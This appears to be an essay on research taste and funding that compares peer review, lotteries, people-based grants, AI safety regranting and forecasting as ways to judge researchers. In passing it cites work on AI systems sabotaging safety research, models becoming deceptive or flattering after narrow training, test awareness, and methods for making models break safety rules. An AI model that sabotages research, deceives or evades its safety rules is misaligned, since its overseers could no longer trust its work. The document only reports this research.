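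Radar was a good example for Bernal. In 1935 the Air Ministry asked Watson-Watt whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its crew. He and his assistant Arnold Wilkins worked out that it couldn't, but that radio waves might detect an aircraft at a distance. Five years later, a chain of radar stations was guiding British fighters against German bombers. Officials had chosen the aim of defending the country against air attack, but their scientists could tell them that they had asked for the wrong device.

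The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had an even more definite goal. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted to limit what each scientist knew about the others' work. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed one another's problems. So a centrally directed project contained something like Polanyi's jigsaw, in which the helpers can all see the same puzzle.

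Polanyi accepted that scientists might willingly take on public tasks in an emergency. Radar and the atomic bomb also used discoveries made by people who had chosen their own problems. Baker pointed out that Ernest Rutherford, whose research on atoms did more than anyone else's to make the bomb possible, had thought it absurd to expect useful energy from his discoveries. The two projects are therefore good evidence that planners can direct research once scientists understand the basic principles, but weaker evidence that planners could have chosen the research that revealed those principles.

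Radar engineers also had a clear test of success, because they could send up an aircraft and see whether they detected it. A manager who wants an AI model that behaves well in ordinary use has no test that clear, as the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

### Who may question scientists?

Polanyi wanted academic science to be "exterritorial", meaning that scientific opinion would govern it even though the public paid for it. He thought people would accept this because they enjoy discoveries for their own sake, as popular interest in astronomy showed.

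Jarvie (2001), in *Science in a Democratic Republic*, objects that Polanyi's view exempts scientists from outside scrutiny. He thinks Polanyi paid too little attention to how science can disrupt society and to the possibility that it needs democratic criticism in the long run. The objection has more force for AI than for astronomy. Someone who can't follow a paper on interpretability may still suffer if developers rely on it and it is wrong. Polanyi gave good reasons for letting experts judge whether such a paper is sound, but those reasons don't settle how much risk other people should have to bear.

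Polanyi opposed planning, and his theory of tacit knowledge also suited that position, since nobody can write a complete plan for work that scientists can't fully describe. Shapin's *An Example of the Good Life*, a review of a book on Polanyi by the historian Mary Jo Nye, places the idea among twentieth-century disputes over politics and economics. Polanyi may have wanted the theory to be true, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but not to reject them.

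### Forests that are easy to count

Britain never became the planned society Bernal had hoped for. But by the mid-1950s, according to The New York Review of Books, most industrialised countries were adopting the administrative techniques he had foreseen. Researchers today are more likely to explain themselves to a manager than to a central planner.

The political scientist James Scott described the danger of such explanations in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). His first example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters wanted to calculate how much timber a forest would yield, which is hard when the trees differ in age and species. They replaced mixed forests with straight rows of a single species. The first trees grew well, but later plantings did much worse. The foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that helped keep the soil fertile,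 none of which appeared in their accounts.

Scott calls the foresters' aim "legibility" and argues that officials who pursue it can destroy the practical know-how that makes an activity succeed. He points to workers who protest by following every written rule exactly. Work slows almost to a halt because the rules leave out much of what people normally do to keep things running.

Suppose a manager asks thirty alignment researchers for quarterly milestones. One of them, who works on interpretability, can promise a working tool by June but can't promise to notice something strange, so she stops spending her afternoons looking through plots. She meets her milestones, but the manager has no record of the discovery she might have made, just as the foresters had no entry for dead wood.

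Still, the foresters harmed the forest only when they replaced its trees with ones that were easier to count. A manager who asks a researcher for an explanation and then lets her carry on has done much less than that. The danger comes when he rewards whatever is easiest to explain. Scott's worst cases also involve governments that could force people to obey, whereas a researcher can usually argue with her manager or leave. Scott didn't oppose all legibility, and he mentions that health officials used hospital records to discover new diseases.

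### Evidence from research organisations

Weapons laboratories are among the most closely managed research organisations. In "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on historical evidence and designers' recollections to argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. Most countries that followed the United States took longer to build a bomb than the Manhattan Project had, although they knew it was possible. Shortages of uranium and money may explain part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without training successors, the weapons might have to be partly reinvented.

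This supports Scott's view that organisations rely on knowledge missing from their documents. But the threat MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is that designers will stop designing, not that managers will ask them for reasons. The American laboratories kept this knowledge for decades under government direction, so direction doesn't necessarily destroy it.

Bell Labs, where Hamming worked, is the usual example of management that left researchers alone. Jon Gertner's history *The Idea Factory* (2012) gives a more mixed picture. Mervin Kelly, later the lab's president, wanted to replace the fragile vacuum tubes in the telephone network with something better, and in 1945 he helped set up a group to study solid materials. When its first amplifier design failed, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain investigated why, and their work led to the transistor in 1947. Kelly had chosen the area but left the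 choice of experiments to the researchers. A telephone monopoly also funded Bell Labs, and survivorship bias may make the lab look better than it was, since people write books about it because it succeeded.

Studies of universities give some idea of what happens when managers reward a number. Bernal himself complained in 1939 that a scientist's future depended on published results "by number and bulk as much as by excellence", as quoted in Occam's Typewriter's *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (2025). Australia later made part of its university funding depend on how much academics published. In 2003 Linda Butler reported that Australia's share of papers in a major index had risen by 25% in a decade, while the country's rank for citation impact had fallen from sixth to tenth among 11 countries. She blamed funding that counted papers and took little account of their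 quality.

Butler's study became a standard warning against metrics. But in 2017 Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström repeated the analysis with more years of data and found that both the number of papers and their quality had increased. Even if Butler was right, she studied a reward based on the number of papers, so we can learn little from her result about what happens when managers ask researchers to explain their choice of problem.

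### What stated reasons make possible

Without stated reasons, personal connections may decide who gets support. Bernal described how British research got money in the 1930s: "Somebody who knows the Prime Minister suggests that something might be done". Polanyi's republic would keep the Prime Minister out, but its members could still favour their friends. If a laboratory head says only that a former student's project feels promising, nobody can tell whether he is responding to the project or the student. If he has to give reasons for every choice, a colleague can check whether he applies the same ones to strangers. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used recorded scores to show that Swedish reviewers had favoured men and applicants with personal ties to reviewers.

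Stated reasons also help newcomers. Someone who has never worked near an experienced alignment researcher can't pick up the field's taste through informal conversation, but she can read that a laboratory wants a method for suppressing test awareness that still works on the next generation of models, and propose one. Insiders keep some advantage because they know what managers like to read. Polanyi wanted universities to appoint the most distinguished scientist available, whatever her subject. That policy would not have helped beginners or subjects too new to have distinguished scientists.

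The clearest benefit is that managers can stop failing work. Los Alamos had planned a plutonium bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another, like a gun. Its scientists knew that the pieces had to meet before stray neutrons set off the reaction. In 1944 measurements of plutonium from a reactor showed that no practical gun would be fast enough. Oppenheimer abandoned the design within weeks and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion with a small group since 1943, when most of his colleagues doubted that it would work.

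Los Alamos therefore gained both from stating a requirement that ended its favoured project and from letting a physicist pursue an idea that few others believed in. A manager of alignment researchers could copy both practices. He could hold the testing project to its five steps and stop it if the method fails on the next model. He could also give the backtracking researcher six months and a modest amount of computing time, and ask her to show colleagues her plots every fortnight. If nothing comes of it, he can give the computing time to someone else without proving that her taste is bad.

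## Should funders judge the proposal or the researcher?

A manager can look at the backtracking researcher's plots every two weeks, but a funder usually has to commit the money before there is much to see. Most public funders ask for a written proposal and have experts score it. A funder can instead pick a researcher whose judgment he trusts and let her decide what to work on. This should help a researcher who has good taste but can't explain it, though it will also help one who has impressed the funder without having good taste.

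### Do reviewers' scores predict results?

At the NIH, a committee of scientists scores each application, and the agency converts the scores into percentile ranks, where 0 is the best. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these ranks with the results of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, a grant ranked about 10 points worse led on average to 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. The drop was larger, at 22%, for papers among the most cited 0.1%. An economist quoted in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* took this to mean that reviewers do, on average, have some idea which grants will do well.

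Li and Agha tested whether reviewers noticed anything that a funder couldn't learn from an applicant's CV. Among grants from the same committee and year, a rank 10 points worse was associated with about 20% fewer citations. Controlling for each applicant's earlier papers reduced this to 15%, and adding earlier grants, experience and institution hardly changed it. So about three-quarters of the relation was not explained by the CV. But reviewers may not have got this extra information from the proposal. The NIH asks them to consider the investigator's skill as well as the idea, and a reviewer who has heard an applicant speak knows things about her that aren't on her CV.

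Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with ranks of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything ranked lower. Among these, rank accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half would have a better rank than one from the less cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect rank of 0, 17% produced no citations.

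These results are compatible because rank predicts citations on average but says little about any single grant. In Fang and colleagues' own data, each point of rank corresponded to an average difference of 9.6 citations, so a 10-point difference corresponded to about 96, which is large given that half the grants had fewer than 128. But grants with the same rank often differed by hundreds of citations. An agency that makes thousands of grants therefore gains by following the ranks, even though an individual applicant has good reason to feel that she has entered a lottery.

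Both studies left out the applications the NIH rejected. A rejected scientist may publish less because she lacks funding, so her later record doesn't show whether the reviewers were right about her idea. But leaving these applications out makes reviewers look worse at predicting than they are. Suppose scores and results both follow a bell curve, and scores would account for 25% of the variation in results if every project got funding. Among the best-scored fifth, they would account for only about 7%, because those applications have similar scores while luck varies as much as before. Fang and colleagues' 1% figure therefore applies to choices among good applications. They accept that reviewers can generally tell a sound application from a seriously flawed one.

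About 1% of the grants that Li and Agha studied had ranks worse than 50, and NIH staff had probably funded these out of order. In this group, grants with worse ranks received more citations. Li and Agha suggest that the staff had spotted promising projects that the committees undervalued. This is a reason to let one person overrule a committee, but staff did so rarely and might have done much worse if they had made every decision.

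### Would another committee agree?

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports a study that copied the NIH's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on which reviewer got an application than on the research it proposed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement from the same project on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.08 among reviewers working alone. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. The members of a panel could therefore leave the meeting confident in their judgment of an application even though another panel had reached a different one.

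This experiment also used a narrow range of applications. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded all of them, some at once and others after revision. Weak applications are easier to agree on. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement in a large European programme, even before reviewers had discussed the proposals.

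Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, and a standard formula shows by how much:

reliability of *k* reviews = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

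At the Norwegian Research Council, the reliability of one review was 0.23, so three reviews together would have a reliability of about 0.47. The council would need 11 reviewers for each application to reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability.

Stable differences between reviewers, such as harshness or leniency, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of it depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer reacted to it. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although they may have had harder applications. A funder therefore can't eliminate the disagreement by dropping a few eccentric reviewers or finding more expert ones. We would expect the same pattern of disagreement whether good scientists have different tastes or are mostly guessing.

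### Drawing lots

Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that funders choose among those at random or by their own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants. In a survey of applicants for those grants, published by Mengyao Liu and colleagues in 2020, 63% accepted random selection and 25% opposed it.

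If a funder can afford half of the top 20% of applications, choosing the better-ranked half improves the average rank by about 5 points compared with drawing lots. At 9.6 citations a point, a draw loses about 48 citations per grant. It also saves less work than it seems to, because reviewers still have to read every application to find the top 20%. But nobody can favour a friend in a fair draw, and because only chance separates the winners from the losers, the funder can compare them years later to learn what its money achieved.

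If funders chose by lottery, the backtracking researcher would need only a plausible proposal, not the most persuasive one. But once she was in the lottery, an excellent hunch would give her no better odds than someone else's poor one.

### Funding people at Howard Hughes

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, funds biomedical scientists rather than projects. Its investigators stay at their universities and can change direction without asking permission. After several years, HHMI reviews what they have achieved. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) describes this system as one that tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. NIH grants, by contrast, have short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and renewal rules that penalize failure. *Funding Breakthrough Research at the NIH* (Azoulay, 2015), a teaching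 case, describes open-ended exploration on these terms as risky for any scientist and close to career suicide for one without tenure.

Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and had similar records. They followed both groups before and after the appointments, and gave most weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI investigators.

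Appointment as an HHMI investigator appeared to raise the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment. The keywords on their papers suggested that they were exploring new topics. Kyle Myers found that the NIH must offer large sums to draw scientists even slightly away from their usual work, but the HHMI investigators seemed to change topics without anyone naming a new one.

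The HHMI investigators' new topics are better evidence of increased exploration than their flops are. Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign of riskier bets, but someone who publishes 39% more papers should have about 39% more flops even if she takes no extra risks. Relative to total output, the biggest hits became about 41% more common (1.96/1.39), while flops became no more common.

### Freedom, time, money or selection?

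An HHMI appointment changes several things at once, and it supports the case for taste only if the freedom to change topics is the one that matters. Longer terms might help by themselves, because a scientist whose next review is years away can risk a failed experiment even if she has to stay on her stated topic. Money pays for staff and equipment and probably leads to more papers, but it less obviously explains why the topics changed.

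Selection is harder to rule out. HHMI appoints people it expects to do well, and its selectors may know about results that an applicant hasn't published yet. Comparing scientists with similar records can't correct for that. The blog Nintil notes that being female seemed about four times as predictive of selection as publishing a lot. It offers several explanations, including that bias elsewhere had left more talented women for HHMI to choose. Whatever the reason, publication counts leave out much of what influenced the choice.

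The prestige of the HHMI name probably explains little of the increase in hits. Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang later tested whether the name itself attracts citations by looking at papers that investigators had published before their appointment. Citations to those papers rose only slightly and briefly.

A funder could separate the other explanations by shortlisting 400 scientists and assigning them at random to four equal groups. The first group would get ordinary grants, and the second would get more money on the same terms. The third would get the larger sum for a longer period, and the fourth would get the same as the third but also be free to change topic. Selection couldn't explain any difference between the groups, because they would be drawn at random from one shortlist. But hits are rare, so even groups of 100 might be too small to show a modest effect.

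HHMI's success also doesn't mean that funders should trust anyone who claims to have taste. Its investigators already had strong records, and although they didn't have to justify each problem beforehand, HHMI later reviewed whether they had done good work with the money. A young alignment researcher with one paper has no such record, and a review after several years might not show whether she had made AI safer.

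### Personal trust in AI safety funding

Several large funders of AI safety work rely on their own searches to find people to fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small funding platform, estimates that Coefficient Giving made $409 million in grants for AI safety and related risks in 2025, and lists that funder's 2026 allocation for catastrophic risks as $1 billion. Coefficient Giving usually finds these grants through its own research rather than applications. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, doesn't respond to most proposals. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which launched in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, takes applications but funds people rather than set projects.

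Some funders go further and give individuals, called regrantors, a budget to distribute on their own judgment. According to Manifund, the FTX Future Fund pioneered the idea. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in its 2025 programme. For 2026, Manifund wants at least that much, and preferably $5 million, which would let it give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each to start.

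The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a larger scheme in which about 40 people can approve quick grants from personal budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Their budgets total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform, expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round in 2026. It mostly gathers recommendations from part-time evaluators, but it also lets some people make immediate grants on their own authority.

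Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for the 2025 programme, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. The average grant was about $14,000, and many only paid for travel to a conference. The largest recipient was Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Five regrantors gave it $365,000, about 18% of the programme's total. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 of that after asking Forethought to apply. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 because its research had influenced his own.

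Manifund publishes the reasons its regrantors give for their grants, and these are often about people. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, because he thought its leader was exceptionally competent, a view he said colleagues had heavily influenced. Thomas Larsen supported a team that studies an obscure question about how AI systems might cooperate after asking several people he trusted and hearing only praise. Readers can't check these explanations without knowing the people involved.

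This arrangement has the clearest advantage for small grants and odd projects. In October 2023 Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for support for his research. Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks of work, and a year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since tested Anthropic's models for signs that their welfare might matter. A committee would probably have spent more than $7,200 of its members' time deciding. Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, since each person hears about only a few good opportunities.

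### Who gets left out

That last argument assumes that regrantors hear about different opportunities. In *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), Manifund looks for people with at least one of "taste, dealflow, and hustle". Dealflow means hearing about promising projects, which depends largely on whom a person knows. Manifund's wish list includes founders it had funded, and it admits that it needs more people with networks unlike its own. If regrantors fund people they know, and some of those people become regrantors, money can circulate within one group for years even if nobody intends to exclude outsiders.

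Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. They know the research well, but they may be slow to see the value of a project that would embarrass their employer.

People who hand out money may also lose some of the judgment that made them worth trusting. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), an evaluator worries that the work could damage evaluators' "epistemic environment" (the conditions in which they form their beliefs), although similar work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had not. Applicants have good reason to agree with someone who controls $500,000 and to keep quiet about their projects' weaknesses.

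A newcomer without a track record or friends in the field may do better with a short application. Manifund reports that the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, almost all of them that year. Applications for its smaller grants, of up to $20,000, take about 15 minutes. But open calls can be very competitive. When grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33.

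The backtracking researcher could use a small grant to check whether her pattern appears in other models. A regrantor who had seen her plots might fund this in days. An equally good researcher who had never met a regrantor would have to describe her own plots in an application, and might fail to make them sound important.

### Have the regrantors chosen well?

Manifund's main evidence is a list of successes. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, which later merged with another group to form Resolution. In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, and divides it by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. By this reckoning, each dollar had grown to $53, and the regrantors' share was worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund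 had spent on regranting in total.

The 20% is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. At 10%, the regrantors' share would be worth about $3.8 million, less than the programme's total cost. The calculation also treats a grant like a share in a company. Investors can eventually find out whether a company makes money, but Coefficient Giving's grant shows only that another funder thinks well of Resolution.

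Manifund also picked its examples after seeing which grants had turned out well, partly by asking an AI model to rank them. On Holden Karnofsky's view of giving, a few successes can justify many failures, so the grants that came to nothing don't by themselves count against Manifund. But a list of successes can't show whether committees or a lottery would have found as many with the same money. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) also discusses some grants that were poorer fits. Outsiders know less about other funders. Longview Philanthropy says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2025) that it sends reports on its private funds only to donors, so that it can support riskier or confidential projects.

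Manifund wants to give more money to regrantors who have made good grants. That is sensible if it can tell which grants were good. If it judges grants by how much the grantees later raise, regrantors will learn to predict what large funders like rather than to find good projects that those funders miss.

A funder could test regrantors more fairly by having a regrantor and a review panel each judge the same 200 applications. It would then fund a random selection of the applications on which they disagreed. After two years, scientists who didn't know which projects the regrantor had preferred would rate the results. These scientists might also disagree with one another, and if they were as unreliable as the Norwegian reviewers, the funder would need about 11 of them for each project.

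## Can taste be tested by predictions made in advance?

A funder may wait years to learn whether he backed the right researcher. The backtracking researcher can give him some evidence sooner, even if she can't say why she likes her project, by writing down what she expects to find, with a probability for each result. Her colleague can score these predictions when the results come in. Because they are written down, she can't leave out her misses later or remember being surer than she was.

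### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person gave and what happened. If *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 when the thing happened and 0 when it didn't, then:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the researcher makes five forecasts before she starts work:

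| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern appears in a second model | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| It predicts backtracking with 80% accuracy | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| Suppressing it halves the amount of backtracking | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| It appears in a model that doesn't write out its reasoning | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| It is stronger in a larger model | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |

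The squared gaps add up to 0.79, so her score is 0.158. One confident miss accounts for more than half of the total.

A researcher can't expect to improve her score by exaggerating or hedging. If she thinks a result is 70% likely, is right about that, and says so, the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The average worsens to 0.30 if she claims to be certain and to 0.25 if she says 50%.

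### How many forecasts it takes

Five forecasts are far too few to tell skill from luck. Suppose her colleague only wants to know whether she does better than a coin at predicting which projects will succeed, and that she is in fact right 70% of the time. He accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference from chance when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting her skill. The standard formula gives the number of yes-or-no forecasts he needs:

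*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5))² ≈ 47

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. At three projects a year, 47 forecasts would take about 16 years. If she were right only 60% of the time, he would need 194 forecasts, which would take about 65 years. To distinguish a researcher who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, a funder would need about 356 forecasts from each.

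This is the argument for forecasting single experiments. At two experiments a week, she would have 47 results in about six months. Her forecasts would provide less evidence than 47 independent ones, though, because many would depend on the same assumption. If the pattern turned out to be a by-product of how she made her plots, a dozen forecasts could fail together.

### Experts outside AI

Economists have collected such forecasts for some time. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how people would perform a task under 15 arrangements of pay and psychological incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, a higher rank or more experience of the setting were no more accurate. A funder would therefore have gained accuracy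 by averaging the experts' forecasts, but not by choosing experts by their CVs.

The experts as a group did better than the non-experts, except at ranking the 15 arrangements by effectiveness. This exception matters because choosing a problem means ranking the options. If two projects would score 60 and 70, someone who forecasts 66 and 64 picks the wrong one despite being off by only 6 points on each. Forecasts of 20 and 30 would lead to the right choice, even though each is off by 40 points.

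The way a question is asked can also slightly affect the answer. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) found in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* that most details of the form made little difference to forecasts, but people gave higher numbers when they answered on a slider with a wider range.

### Which AI idea will work better?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, ran a test closer to alignment researchers' work. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules. The task was to predict, without seeing the results, which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and gave each of five topics, including alignment, to five people who knew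 it. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction and wrote down a reason for it.

The majority vote of the five experts was right for 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. By the calculation above, 45 pairs are almost enough to detect 70% accuracy, so the vote's true accuracy is probably lower than that. The result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 63%, so the vote could still be a little better than chance.

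Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each topic, and these five had a combined accuracy of 60%. The selection used the same 45 pairs, which inflates that figure. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs each, the luckiest would be right about 69% of the time on average. The experts also agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but coin-tossers would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own answer counts toward the majority.

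The experts often favoured the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one, a mistake Adrià Garriga-Alonso would recognise from his years in Bayesian machine learning. But they had only short summaries, and a researcher usually knows more than that about a project she is considering.

An AI system built by Wen and colleagues did better. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the pairs the experts judged and 77% of the full set of 1,585. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which it could not have seen, it was right 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as chance.

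When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model to write out its reasoning before it answered, its accuracy was 48%. They suspect the reasoning was bad, since the model had produced it before it was good at the task. The version that scored 77%, which they call a black box, gives no reasons. A funder who used it would be relying on unexplained judgment, but would know how often that judgment had been right.

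*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small models trained on past outcomes can match or beat leading models at this task. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), models without this training beat chance when choosing between two solutions to a machine learning problem, but are far from perfect. Being able to write a convincing plan doesn't seem to help models much with prediction. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), leading models' proposals scored 4.8 to 6.0 out of 10 for feasibility, but the highest score for how closely they matched what scientists went on to do was only 3.3.

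### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

Funders usually rate proposals, and those ratings contain forecasts, because a reviewer who calls an idea exciting partly expects it to work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such forecasts by having people carry out 43 ideas that expert reviewers had already rated. The ideas were about how to prompt language models, and 19 came from researchers and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They assigned each idea at random to someone interested in its topic, who spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

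| Source of ideas | Average overall rating before | Average overall rating after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| AI system | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI system's ideas were rated higher at first, but their ratings fell by nearly two points out of ten once somebody tried them, while the ratings of the researchers' ideas fell by about 0.6. The last column matters more for a funder choosing among proposals, because it shows that an idea's first rating barely predicted its later one within each group. Among the AI system's ideas, those first rated more exciting even tended to be rated less exciting later, with a correlation of −0.32, though a correlation of that size could easily be chance with 24 ideas.

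Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated the idea on that basis. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that they had overlooked in the written ideas. Six of the AI system's ideas included studies with human judges, but the people carrying out the experiments used automatic scoring instead to save money. Leaving those six out didn't change the main result.

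The correlations are weaker evidence against taste than they seem. With 19 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one of more than 0.5. Reviewers also disagree a great deal, which lowers the measured correlation. If half of the variation in each set of ratings were noise, even a perfect link between an idea's promise and its outcome would produce a correlation of only 0.5. The later ratings are still opinions, though better informed. The ideas were all prompting methods that one person could try within three months, and reviewers may be better or worse at judging a five-year agenda.

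### Measuring taste by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores research judgment without asking for probabilities. People and AI models worked on eight machine learning problems, such as choosing a model's training data. They described experiments in words, and a separate AI system wrote the code, ran each experiment and reported the results. Each participant had 40 hours of computing time on one chip. A participant who matches another's final result in half the time is scored as having twice the taste.

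Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with 2.3 times less computing, although the true figure could plausibly be between 1.15 and 4.37. Their experiment used results to judge who was right, whereas the TASTE study had only researchers' preferences.

The method works only because each problem comes with a score that a computer can calculate within hours. The experts and models also didn't choose the problems. A researcher who did well would have shown good taste in experiments, but that wouldn't help anyone decide whether to prefer the testing project to the backtracking project.

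### Forecasts in alignment research

Forecasting has also been tested in alignment research. Training a model on data with one narrow flaw can sometimes make it misbehave in many other ways, and developers usually discover this only after training. Chen and colleagues trained 17 models on various datasets and turned the results into more than 5,000 questions about whether a particular dataset would make a particular model noticeably worse in some way, such as more deceptive or more inclined to flatter. Their best forecasting system had a Brier score of 0.134, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, but a fairer baseline is 0.172, the score for always answering 22%, because the bad behaviour appeared in only about 22% of the test cases. Leading AI models that simply read the question and a sample of the data did little better than chance.

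Chen and colleagues tested AI systems, but an alignment researcher could answer the same questions. Since the models have already been trained, she could make fifty forecasts in a day or two and see her score at once. However, Chen and colleagues measured the behaviour with multiple-choice questions, so her score would show how well she predicts a model's answers on a test rather than its behaviour in ordinary use.

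The little evidence about human researchers suggests that they predict results poorly. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers predicted the main findings of each of six experiments. Their predictions were poor, even though in each case one of them was about to run the experiment.

Some alignment researchers have recorded their own predictions. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, led a small team that studied an AI trained to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, and the team wanted to know what the AI had learned to pursue. Each member wrote down predictions during the project, partly to guard against hindsight bias and partly to notice when they were surprised. Before publishing the results, Turner posted the questions so that outsiders could make predictions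 too, and he promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches. One question was whether a simple tool could read the cheese's position from activity halfway through the network with over 70% accuracy. One reader put the chance at 60% and another at 70%.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests that people across the field check how well they understand AI systems by trying to predict the results of safety tests before running them.

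### What a good score can hide

A forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions. On 5 May 2024 the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, reproduces the first, in which he was 99% sure that the paper would have people look at what activates parts of the model and judge whether it makes sense. Someone who made only forecasts like that would have an excellent Brier score. The AI agents in *rTaste* (2026) forecast whether their own experiments would pass a threshold that the agents chose themselves, so an agent could in principle have made success almost certain.

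Casper's list included outcomes he didn't expect. He reports in *EIS XIII* (2024) that everything he had thought more likely than not happened, and nothing else on the list did. But he judged the results himself. He decided that the paper had shown a useful kind of task but had not removed a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could, and a more generous judge might have disagreed.

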